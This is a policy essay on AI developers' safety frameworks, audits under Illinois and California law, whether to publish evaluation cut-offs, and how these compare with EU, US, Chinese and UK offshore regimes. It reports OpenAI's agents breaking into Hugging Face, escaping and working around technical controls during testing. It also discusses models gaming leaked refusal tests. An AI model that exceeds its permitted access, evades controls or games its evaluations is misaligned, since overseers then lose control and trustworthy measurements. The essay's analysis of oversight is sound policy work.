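Birch: 365 × 50 = 18,250

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover the ten topics? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the developer follow it? | Not for ten days | Yes |
| Are there material deviations? | Probably one | None |
| Has the developer substantially complied? | Arguable | Yes |
| Possible penalty | Up to $1 million | None |
| Dangerous requests that got through | 455 | 18,250 |

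The Act doesn't require the auditor to report the last row, even though Birch let through about 40 times as many dangerous requests as Alder.

Auditors could disagree about whether Alder substantially complied. One might conclude that it did, because the filter met the standard on 355 days and the failure was small. Another might conclude that it did not, because a manager knowingly broke the most important promise in the framework, which was to take the model offline. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so either conclusion would be defensible, but both auditors should describe the ten days when the filter missed the standard.

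The auditor can truthfully certify that Birch complied, but can't call the 95 per cent limit a deviation or conclude from the audit that Birch's model is safe. The recommendations that the Act requires are about how to ensure compliance, and Birch already complies. The auditor may add that 95 per cent seems low, but might hesitate to, because Birch decides whom to hire next year. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* describes the law as aiming to establish safety standards, but the only standard for Birch's filter is the one Birch chose.

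An auditor could use the ban on misleading statements, also in Section 10, to get a little closer to judging adequacy. If Birch claimed that its filter made a biological attack practically impossible, the auditor could ask whether Birch had reasonable grounds for the claim. But Birch can avoid that question by publishing the figure without claiming that it is good enough. The framework must also describe how Birch reviews the adequacy of its safeguards. The auditor can check that the review took place as described, but the Act doesn't require Birch to reach the right answer.

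After the audit, Alder can easily avoid another violation by lowering its promise to 99 per cent and publishing a justification within 30 days. If it then stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests every day of the following year, 3,650 will get through, eight times as many as in the year of the breach, and the auditor will find no deviation. Because the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after the first violation, a company has the strongest incentive to loosen its rule just after breaking it.

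### TechNet's objection

The audit was contentious in committee. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in the bill that would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added rules on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of confidential information. These and other amendments were based on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation.

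This did not satisfy TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee on 20 May that Illinois would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, answered that legal staff and a working group of lawmakers had found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms able to carry out the audits. The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House by 110 to 0.

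OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. OpenAI argued that similar state laws could create a national standard aimed at the most capable models, and Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praised "enforceable accountability". The design probably also suits them because an audit against their own rules is less threatening than one against someone else's.

Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that audits would be an expensive burden on companies with few or no lawyers. This objection is not very persuasive, because the audit duty applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue. Kudon argued that this will not seem like much as the industry grows, but a company with that much revenue can still afford an auditor.

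TechNet's objection is more serious, and Didech doesn't really answer it. He showed that capable auditors exist, but TechNet objected that they would have no agreed standard to apply. Without one, competent auditors could still disagree, as they could over Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

Auditing developers against their own frameworks does avoid part of the problem, because Alder's auditor doesn't need a national standard to tell that 99 falls short of 99.9. The auditor's opinion also isn't final, since only a court can impose the penalty for breaking a framework, and the attorney general must sue first.

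But the auditor still has to make subjective judgements, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, or whether a single sentence about outside assessors "describes" a developer's approach. Internal controls are also difficult to assess. Financial auditors can use published models of good internal control, but the Act doesn't name any for frontier developers. ISAE 3000 makes suitable criteria a precondition, but Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor even if its framework is too vague to audit.

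So the strength of TechNet's objection depends largely on how clearly the developer writes its criteria. A company that wants an objective audit can replace "sufficiently" with a number and a method of measurement. But the penalties discourage this, because the attorney general can far more easily prove that Alder fell short of 99.9 per cent than that another company's safeguards were not "sufficient".

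Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who supports the bill as a modest first step, worries that such baseline standards could become the long-term norm. A state could reduce this danger by requiring every threshold in a framework to come with a measure, a test method and a date, without choosing the safety levels itself. New York's rule-making office might be able to require some of this, but New York doesn't require audits. The Illinois Act doesn't expressly give any agency the power to write auditing standards, but the state's emergency management agency can recommend changes to the law in its yearly reports, the first due by 1 January 2029.

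A federal law could set the national standards TechNet wants. Illinois would let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own rules, but only if that standard required equivalent audits and incident reporting. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because it is voluntary and has no rules for reporting incidents. The federal government could also challenge the Illinois law in court. In July 2026, Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to the California or New York laws, but thought the Illinois law might be more vulnerable to one because it requires audits.

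## Whether developers should publish their criteria

The three state laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but leave it unclear whether these include internal cut-offs for test scores. Whether a developer should publish more depends on what it would be publishing.

Suppose a developer's framework contains a rule about biology. Before each release, staff test how well the model can guide a novice through laboratory work on dangerous viruses, and they restrict access if the score exceeds a cut-off. The developer could publish any of five things:

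- the framework, including this rule
- the numerical cut-off, which is 60 per cent
- the content of the test, which is 200 questions with their correct answers
- the evidence, such as the model's replies and the staff's messages about the score
- the auditor's report.

Few people could do harm with the rule itself, but the 200 answers might help someone solve a problem in the laboratory, and the messages might name a customer. A good argument for publishing one of the five items therefore may not justify publishing another.

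### The case for publication

Readers need the criteria to understand an audit's conclusion. If an auditor reports only that the developer restricted every model that scored above its cut-off, readers can't tell how strict the cut-off was. A developer with a cut-off of 95% could have sold unrestricted access to a model that answered 90% of the test questions correctly, which a cut-off of 60% would have ruled out, and the auditor's statement would still be true. This is why ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be available to a report's users.

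Readers need to know how hard the test is as well as the cut-off. If trained virologists average 55 per cent, a cut-off of 60 per cent lets the developer release a model that scores higher than the average virologist. Publishing the virologists' average would tell readers this without revealing any of the 200 questions.

Publication also lets outsiders criticise the criteria. An auditor checks what the developer hired them to check, and may not raise other problems. A virologist who doesn't work for the developer might notice that a test in the framework skips the hardest step in growing a virus. Outsiders can also compare developers, as Stelling and colleagues did when they scored twelve published frameworks.

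After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders compared the incident with OpenAI's published definition of a Critical cybersecurity capability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that it "looks awfully like" the model involved met the definition, and he asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI later designated its model Astra as Critical. There is no evidence that the criticism caused this decision, but OpenAI made it while people who knew the definition were watching how the company applied it.

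Publishing the criteria also helps employees. An engineer who sees a colleague release a model without a safety review can tell that this breaks a rule only if she knows the rule. If the rule is public, she can also describe the problem to a regulator without revealing a confidential policy. This matters most at a company where staff hesitate to complain. California has accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

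Publication also lets people see when a developer loosens a rule. Critics could compare Anthropic's old pledge to pause with its replacement because both versions were public. If the invented developer moved an unpublished cut-off from 60 to 70, its public framework would not change. Developers also have to keep their old versions online with dates, or outsiders will depend on somebody having saved a copy.

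Finally, a public promise is easier to enforce. Customers and officials may rely on a company's description of its safety measures, and a false description can count as deception. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this reasoning when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive.

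OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Without those public assurances, the state would have had less to support a claim of deception. It could still have argued that the tests were dangerous, as it does in a separate public nuisance claim. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on either claim.

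Regulators can sometimes also enforce unpublished rules. The same complaint alleges that OpenAI did not comply with its own internal policies. But a regulator has to know an internal policy exists before it can ask for a copy, and customers and journalists can't demand one.

Publishing criteria doesn't make an audit unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't give people well-founded trust in frontier developers, because public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. If the invented developer publishes its cut-off of 60 and announces that a model scored 58, readers can see that the reported score is below the cut-off, but they still need somebody to check that staff tested the right model and counted the score correctly.

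### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after California's law began requiring developers to follow their frameworks. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking its own framework, and therefore the law.

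The Midas Project argued that the High cybersecurity rating was enough for the framework to require safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It relied on a clarification in its safety report for the model, under which the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

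| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are required | The model is High for cybersecurity | The model is High for cybersecurity and has long-range autonomy |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex qualified | Yes | No, judging by proxy tests and the opinion of OpenAI's experts |
| Result | Deviation | Compliance |

OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it used proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't be sure the new model lacked this ability, because one of the company's earlier, less advanced models had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

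OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently in the two halves of its test. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached its High threshold for hacking, but it treated the model as High anyway, as "a precautionary approach" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It had no definitive answer on autonomy either, yet it treated that ability as absent. The proxy results may justify the difference. But if OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

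Like other critics, Calvin rejected OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was calling its criteria unclear instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and mainly requires the company to follow the plan and not lie about it.

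The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegation since. The California lawsuit that followed in November concerns the Hugging Face attack and other incidents with OpenAI's agents.

Because OpenAI published its framework, a small group with no access to the company's offices found a possible deviation within five days and could quote the rule it thought the company had broken. OpenAI then had to say publicly which reading of the rule it preferred and what evidence it had. Now that it has done so, it can hardly call the same rule ambiguous again if it releases a High model that clearly has long-range autonomy.

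But because the wording was unclear, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had complied. OpenAI published its narrower reading along with the model, so critics had no chance to object before the release. A developer could avoid most of this by publishing its interpretation of an ambiguous rule before testing the model. It could also define the trigger more precisely, for example as completing half of a stated set of tasks that take an expert eight hours. People might still think eight hours was too many, but they could look up whether the model had reached the threshold.

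Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, an article in Romanian, relays a September 2026 Fortune report on a later dispute over risk levels missing from OpenAI's publications. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI is supposed to give each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, and these levels determine the safeguards. The Midas Project found no such levels in the documents published with a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or Astra in September.

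OpenAI answered that it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the basis of its approach to severe risks. The Midas Project points out that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories in the newer framework.

Outsiders can see that OpenAI didn't publish the levels, but they can't tell whether it assigned them privately. An auditor could settle that by asking for the records. If OpenAI did assign them, the dispute is about whether it should have published them. If it didn't, it may have skipped the step that determines its safeguards, which would be much more serious.

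### The case against publication

#### Attackers

An attacker who knows a safeguard's exact threshold can stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. The figure is public, and criminals learned to split large sums into smaller deposits. Congress made such splitting a crime in 1986.

Something similar could happen with an AI model. Suppose a developer reviews any account that sends more than 20 suspicious requests a day. An attacker who wants 300 answers and knows this number can open 15 accounts and send 20 requests from each. An attacker who doesn't know it might cautiously send five from each, which would take 60 accounts. The attack is still possible when the number is secret, but it takes more effort and is easier to notice.

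An attacker gains less from knowing the cut-off for a model's capabilities than from knowing what triggers monitoring. If the cut-off is 60 per cent, he learns only that the unrestricted models score no higher than that. He can't change the score by behaving carefully, and he would learn more about how useful a model is by asking it a few questions. The experience with bank reports therefore supports keeping monitoring thresholds secret, but gives little reason to hide the cut-off used to decide whether a model goes on sale.

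#### Spoiled tests

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a test, a model may learn the answers without getting any better at the underlying skill. In 2023, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its reported results. This happened even though the BIG-bench files contained a unique marker to help developers filter them out.

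This matters more for some models than for others. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

How publishing a test affects safety also depends on what the test measures. If a model memorises the answers to a virology test, it looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may restrict it unnecessarily. A leaked test of refusals makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests and the developer publishes all 1,000. The next model may learn to refuse every request on the list but still answer one in ten other dangerous requests. The developer would report a refusal rate of 100 per cent when the real rate was 90 per cent.

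A company can also prepare for a test on purpose. Volkswagen's engineers knew how regulators measured emissions in the laboratory, and they wrote software that detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and define their own measures where necessary. An auditor who writes new questions should therefore hide them from both the developer and the public until the test is over.

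Some test content is dangerous to publish, because a good question about a hard laboratory step, with its answer, partly teaches the reader how to do it. In 2024, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI filtered out sensitive material before publishing 3,668 multiple-choice questions that indicate whether a model has knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Such a set lets outsiders run a rough check, but it can't replace a harder private test.

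These are strong reasons to keep questions and answers private. They don't apply to the cut-off, since a model can't use the number 60 to answer a question about viruses.

#### Liability

A lawyer who reviews a framework before publication will look for sentences that somebody could use against the company, and will prefer a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" to a percentage. If publication makes every sentence a legal risk, the company may publish more but make weaker commitments.

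Recent lawsuits show that the risk is real. In November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and used the companies' own warnings as evidence. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that things go very badly. It also cites Anthropic's statement that the harm from an AI catastrophe could be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite.

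California likewise drew on OpenAI's disclosures, which called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and described how agents could work around technical controls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state replied that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous.

These cases show that plaintiffs use what companies publish, but not that companies respond by writing vaguer criteria. Most of the quoted statements are also warnings about danger, not thresholds. Karnofsky provides more relevant evidence. He admits he would have wanted a far less ambitious first policy at Anthropic if he had known how people would treat later changes. But he was worried about accusations of dishonesty, and he was describing what he would have done, not what a company did.

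Staying silent carries legal risks too. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than it had disclosed publicly. The state cited that figure in its complaint and accused the company of hiding the details. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively, and the Associated Press quotes its spokesman as saying it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

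The fines themselves may not frighten a large developer. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both of the named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court might count differently, for example by the number of people misled. The state also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works. Those demands give a company's lawyers more reason for caution than the fine does.

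Lawmakers can instead encourage developers to be precise. Anthropic made its statement about insurers in a document it filed to sell shares to the public, where American law requires companies to warn investors of important risks. A company that is vague there can be sued for leaving something out. If the law also required a number for each threshold, writing "appropriate" would no longer be the safer choice. An attorney general could help by being lenient towards a developer that narrowly misses a precise promise and reports it promptly.

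#### Commercial secrets

Developers also worry about what competitors could learn. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

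That is plausible for training data, since a rival could copy a good selection of sources. It is much less plausible for safety thresholds, because knowing that a company restricts models scoring above 60 per cent doesn't help a rival build a model that scores that high. xAI had published numerical limits on dishonesty and on answers to restricted queries four months earlier, so it apparently did not think a rival would gain much from them.

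The evidence behind a decision can contain secrets, though. Test records may show how a company gets the best performance out of a model, or what an unreleased model can do. Internal messages may reveal a launch date. Publishing all of this evidence could also make staff less frank, because an engineer who expects to read her doubts in a newspaper may not write them down, which would leave the auditor with less evidence.

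### Arrangements between publication and secrecy

A developer can publish a document and mark what it has removed. The state laws already require some explanation of redactions, but how useful it is depends on the developer. Readers learn almost nothing from a black bar across half a page. The developer could instead print a note in the gap, such as "We removed the number of suspicious requests that leads to a review, because publishing it would help people avoid review. Our auditor has the full text." Readers would then know what was missing, and the auditor could confirm that the developer had removed only that number and not an embarrassing exception.

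Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for audit reports. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. The company should send the regulator's copy automatically. If officials have to ask for it after an accident, they may spend months arguing about what the company must hand over, as California and OpenAI did.

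If only an auditor and a regulator see the full text, everyone else has to trust them. The auditor can reduce the trust required by publishing a range instead of the exact figure. For example, it could state that the secret cut-off was between 50 and 65 per cent. A reader who thinks any model above 40 per cent is dangerous would then know enough to object.

A developer can also publish later. Exam boards keep a paper secret until students have sat it, and then often release it so teachers can see what it tested. A developer could do the same with harmless test questions once it has stopped using them. It would need new questions for the next model, which is expensive, but outsiders could check whether the old ones were any good.

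Delaying publication is also useful when an audit finds security weaknesses. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. If an auditor found that an old password still opened the server holding a model's weights, the public report could leave out the details until the developer had fixed the problem. The publication date should be set in advance, because a company that promises to publish when the information is "no longer sensitive" may put it off indefinitely.

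### A fingerprint for a secret cut-off

A developer could raise a secret cut-off from 60 to 70 after the model has scored 65, to keep the model under it. Giving the auditor a dated copy of the criteria before the test prevents this. If the developer hasn't hired an auditor yet, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the criteria file before the test and use it later to prove what the cut-off was.

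A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a 60 in the file to 70 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its string, or to make two different files with the same string.

The developer would use it like this:

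1. Staff write a file that contains the rule, the version of the test, the scoring method and the cut-off of 60. They add a long random string of characters.
2. They run the hash function on the file and get the fingerprint.
3. Before testing the model, the company publishes the fingerprint somewhere that records the date reliably and that it can't edit afterwards, such as a public register or a newspaper.
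4. Staff test the model and record its score of 65.
5. The company gives the auditor the original file, including the random string.
6. The auditor runs the same function on the file. If the result matches the published fingerprint, nobody has changed the file since step 3. The auditor then compares 65 with 60 and reports that the model exceeded the cut-off.

If the company gives the auditor a file with 70 in it, the file's fingerprint won't match the published one. The public can check that the company published a fingerprint before the test, and the auditor can report whether the file matched it, without either number being made public.

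The random string prevents rivals from guessing the cut-off. A cut-off in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so a rival who could guess the rest of the file would need to run the function at most 101 times to find the matching version. If the file also contains 256 random bits, the rival would have to search through about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

Publishing a fingerprint of the cut-off fixes it in advance but doesn't make it strict. A developer can still choose a lenient cut-off, such as 95, or a vague criterion containing the word "appropriate". It could also publish fingerprints for cut-offs of 60, 70 and 80, and later show the auditor only the file that suits its result. A public register with one numbered entry for each test would stop that. Or the developer could test the model privately, see a score of 65 and then publish a fingerprint for 70. To catch this,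 the auditor has to compare the date of the fingerprint with the logs of every earlier test. If the developer claims to have lost the file, the auditor should report that the developer could not show what its cut-off was.

The idea is older than computers. In 1676, the English scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a jumble of letters, which kept the law secret but let him prove later that he had known it. Software makers now routinely publish fingerprints so that users can check their downloads. None of the three state laws requires a developer to publish one, but any developer could start with its next model, since creating a fingerprint takes less than a second and costs nothing.

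Most developers could publish more of their criteria than they do without much risk, as long as they withhold the numbers an attacker could exploit.

| Item | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, with all earlier versions | Everyone | Readers can understand an audit, compare developers and notice when a rule becomes looser |
| The developer's interpretation of unclear rules | Everyone, before it tests the model | The developer can't choose the convenient reading afterwards |
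| Cut-offs for a model's capabilities | Everyone. If the developer keeps one secret, the auditor and regulator, with a fingerprint published before the test | The numbers help readers far more than attackers |
| Numbers that trigger monitoring or account reviews | Auditor and regulator | Attackers could stay just below them |
| The developer's test questions and answers | Auditor now, and everyone once the developer retires them, if they are harmless | Models could learn the answers, and some answers are dangerous |
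| The auditor's own test questions | Only the auditor until the test is over | The developer could prepare the model for them |
| Logs, messages and records of tests | Auditor, and the regulator when it investigates | They contain private and commercial information, and staff write more frankly if the public won't read them |
| Auditor's report | Everyone, with marked redactions, and the full text for the board and regulator | The public can learn the result without learning about weaknesses that the developer hasn't repaired |

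## How developers' criteria compare with standards set by governments

The three state laws specify which topics a developer must cover but let the developer decide the content. The European Union goes further by requiring companies to define measurable levels of danger and justify them to a regulator. The US federal government has its own threshold but keeps it secret. China publishes exact pass rates for a different kind of harm.

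### Duties from Brussels, risk tiers from the company

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the "provider" (the company that puts a model on the market) of any general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

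The EU AI Act gives little detail on how developers should meet its requirements. The detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

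Under that chapter, each company writes its own framework, which must cover at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, the company must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the current model has reached.

The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It must leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests underestimate the model. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before continuing development, release or use.

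Birch, the invented company whose filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests, could meet Illinois's requirements by publishing that figure without defending it. Under the Code, Birch would also have to argue that 95 per cent is enough. The Code doesn't give a figure of its own, so someone has to judge whether Birch's argument is good enough.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does that job. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

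The EU's AI Office can review whether a developer's criteria are adequate and act on the result, which no American state official can do. But neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice states how much risk is acceptable, so the Office could accept quite different risk tiers from two companies that both justified them well.

The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one the company has already assessed, or the company looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

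These outsiders evaluate the model, but the Code doesn't ask them to audit the company. The right two questions to ask are whether the company's framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, but the company answers both itself, at least once a year, and sends its answers to the AI Office.

The EU's AI Office receives a developer's full framework and a report on each model. The developer has to publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. California requires large developers to publish the framework itself, though they may redact parts of it. People in Europe may therefore learn more about a developer's rules because of Californian law than because of European law.

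### A classified threshold in Washington

The US federal scheme is even more secretive. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers share frontier models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The benchmark used to test these models and the threshold on it are both classified.

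There are good reasons to classify a benchmark, since a foreign government may be able to infer from its targets what American officials worry about. It is harder to justify keeping the threshold secret, as with developers' cut-offs.

After the Hugging Face break-in, critics could compare the incident with OpenAI's published definition of a Critical cyber capability, but nobody outside the government could compare it with the federal threshold, because that threshold is secret. If officials had announced that the model was below the threshold, the public could not have known whether it was low or high, or whether it had been set that week.

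An official could also change a secret threshold to help a friendly company or punish an unfriendly one. I don't know of any evidence that this has happened, but secrecy would make it hard to find out. The government could reduce suspicion by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the threshold before each test and letting members of the congressional intelligence committees check the threshold against it afterwards.

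An external auditor can hardly use a classified criterion. Auditors without a security clearance can't read it, and those with one could report only to other cleared readers, which would exclude the company's customers and probably most of its board.

### Pass rates in China

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is far easier to read. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and largely follows a technical document from February 2024. It is officially a recommended standard, but companies use it for the safety assessment required to register a public chatbot or similar service. It specifies how much a provider must check and what result the provider must achieve.

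| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

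The tests in the last two rows complement each other, because a model that refused everything would pass the fourth perfectly but fail the fifth. Without the fifth test, a provider could get a good safety score with a useless product.

The standard concerns content, and its list of 31 risks includes inciting subversion of the state, ethnic discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers in sensitive services. It sets no pass rate for tests of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen or escapes human control. A 95 per cent pass rate may be tolerable for rude answers, but for dangerous biology requests it is exactly as lax as Birch's filter.

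Even for content, the numbers are less strict than they look. The provider compiles its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, so it can fill the bank with easy ones. With a sample of 300, a model whose true refusal rate is 93 per cent on questions it should refuse will still reach 95 per cent by chance in about one sample out of ten. A provider that drew five samples without disclosing it would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one pass.

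An auditor can deal with both problems by writing some new questions and asking how many times the provider ran the test. Officials at China's internet regulator already do something like the first when they question a model themselves before letting a service register.

### The four approaches side by side

| | Developers' frameworks | EU Act and Code | US order of June 2026 | Chinese standard |
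|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | The developer | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The government | The government |
| How precise is it? | Mostly words, with some internal cut-offs | Tiers must be measurable, but no level is fixed | Unknown to the public | Exact sample sizes and pass rates |
| Who can read it? | Everyone, except for the internal cut-offs | The AI Office in full, the public in summary | People with clearance | Everyone |
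| Who checks? | The developer, some outside evaluators, and yearly auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | The government, if the developer takes part | The provider or an assessor it hires, then the regulator |
| How fast can it change? | Within weeks | Within weeks for a company's tiers, and probably years for the Code | At the government's discretion, out of public view | Over a year from the 2024 document to the national standard |
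| Can readers compare companies? | Roughly | The AI Office can, the public less so | No | On pass rates, though each company uses its own questions |
| What does failure cost? | Bad publicity, and up to $1 million for a first violation of a state law | Up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the EU market | No penalty for staying out | Refusal of registration, or suspension of the service |

A threshold written by a government isn't necessarily strict or public. The federal threshold may be excellent, but the public can't assess it because it isn't public. xAI's limit on dishonesty was public, though far too lax.

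The Chinese column shows that a state can write criteria precise enough for two auditors to agree. Those criteria cover a harm that is comparatively easy to count, because a person can read an answer and decide whether it is acceptable. Severe harms such as epidemics can't be counted this way, so a government that wanted equally exact rules for them would face most of the measurement problems developers face now.

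Under the arrangement in the EU column, the company proposes a standard and an official with real power judges it. Britain has used a stronger version on its oil platforms for more than thirty years.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He concluded that the night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a permit system to prevent this, but workers routinely departed from the written procedure.

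A government inspector visited the Piper Alpha oil platform in June 1988, the month before it exploded. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found the official inspections too superficial to be of much use in assessing how the company managed safety. He also thought the regulations focused too much on particular equipment. An operator could have all the required lifeboats without considering how a fire might stop people from reaching them.

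Cullen recommended that each operator write a safety case and submit it to the regulator. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). By November 1995, HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation in British waters.

The regime works roughly like this:

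1. The operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident on its installation.
2. It shows that it has reduced each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That means adopting a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
3. HSE's specialists assess the case and can send it back. It is illegal to operate the installation until they accept it.
4. Inspectors then visit to check that the operator does what the case promises.

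The operator writes the argument because it knows the installation best, but it doesn't decide whether the argument is good enough. HSE also supplies some of the numbers. For example, a platform needs a temporary refuge where workers can shelter from fire and smoke, and HSE's guidance puts the highest acceptable chance of losing that refuge in an accident at about 1 in 1,000 a year.

No accident in British waters since then has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha. Safety cases probably helped, but it is difficult to say how much because the industry changed its equipment, training and management in the same years. Accepting a safety case also doesn't ensure that the machinery is maintained. HSE inspected about a hundred installations between 2004 and 2007 and found poor maintenance on many of them. The Nimrod case also showed that a safety case doesn't protect anyone if the people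 writing it treat it as a formality.

The EU's Code resembles the offshore regime up to the third step. A developer sends the AI Office its report by the time it puts a model on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for the Office to accept the report. A bad safety case delays an offshore operator, whereas a developer with a bad report can keep its model on the market until the Office intervenes, by which time millions of people may be using it.

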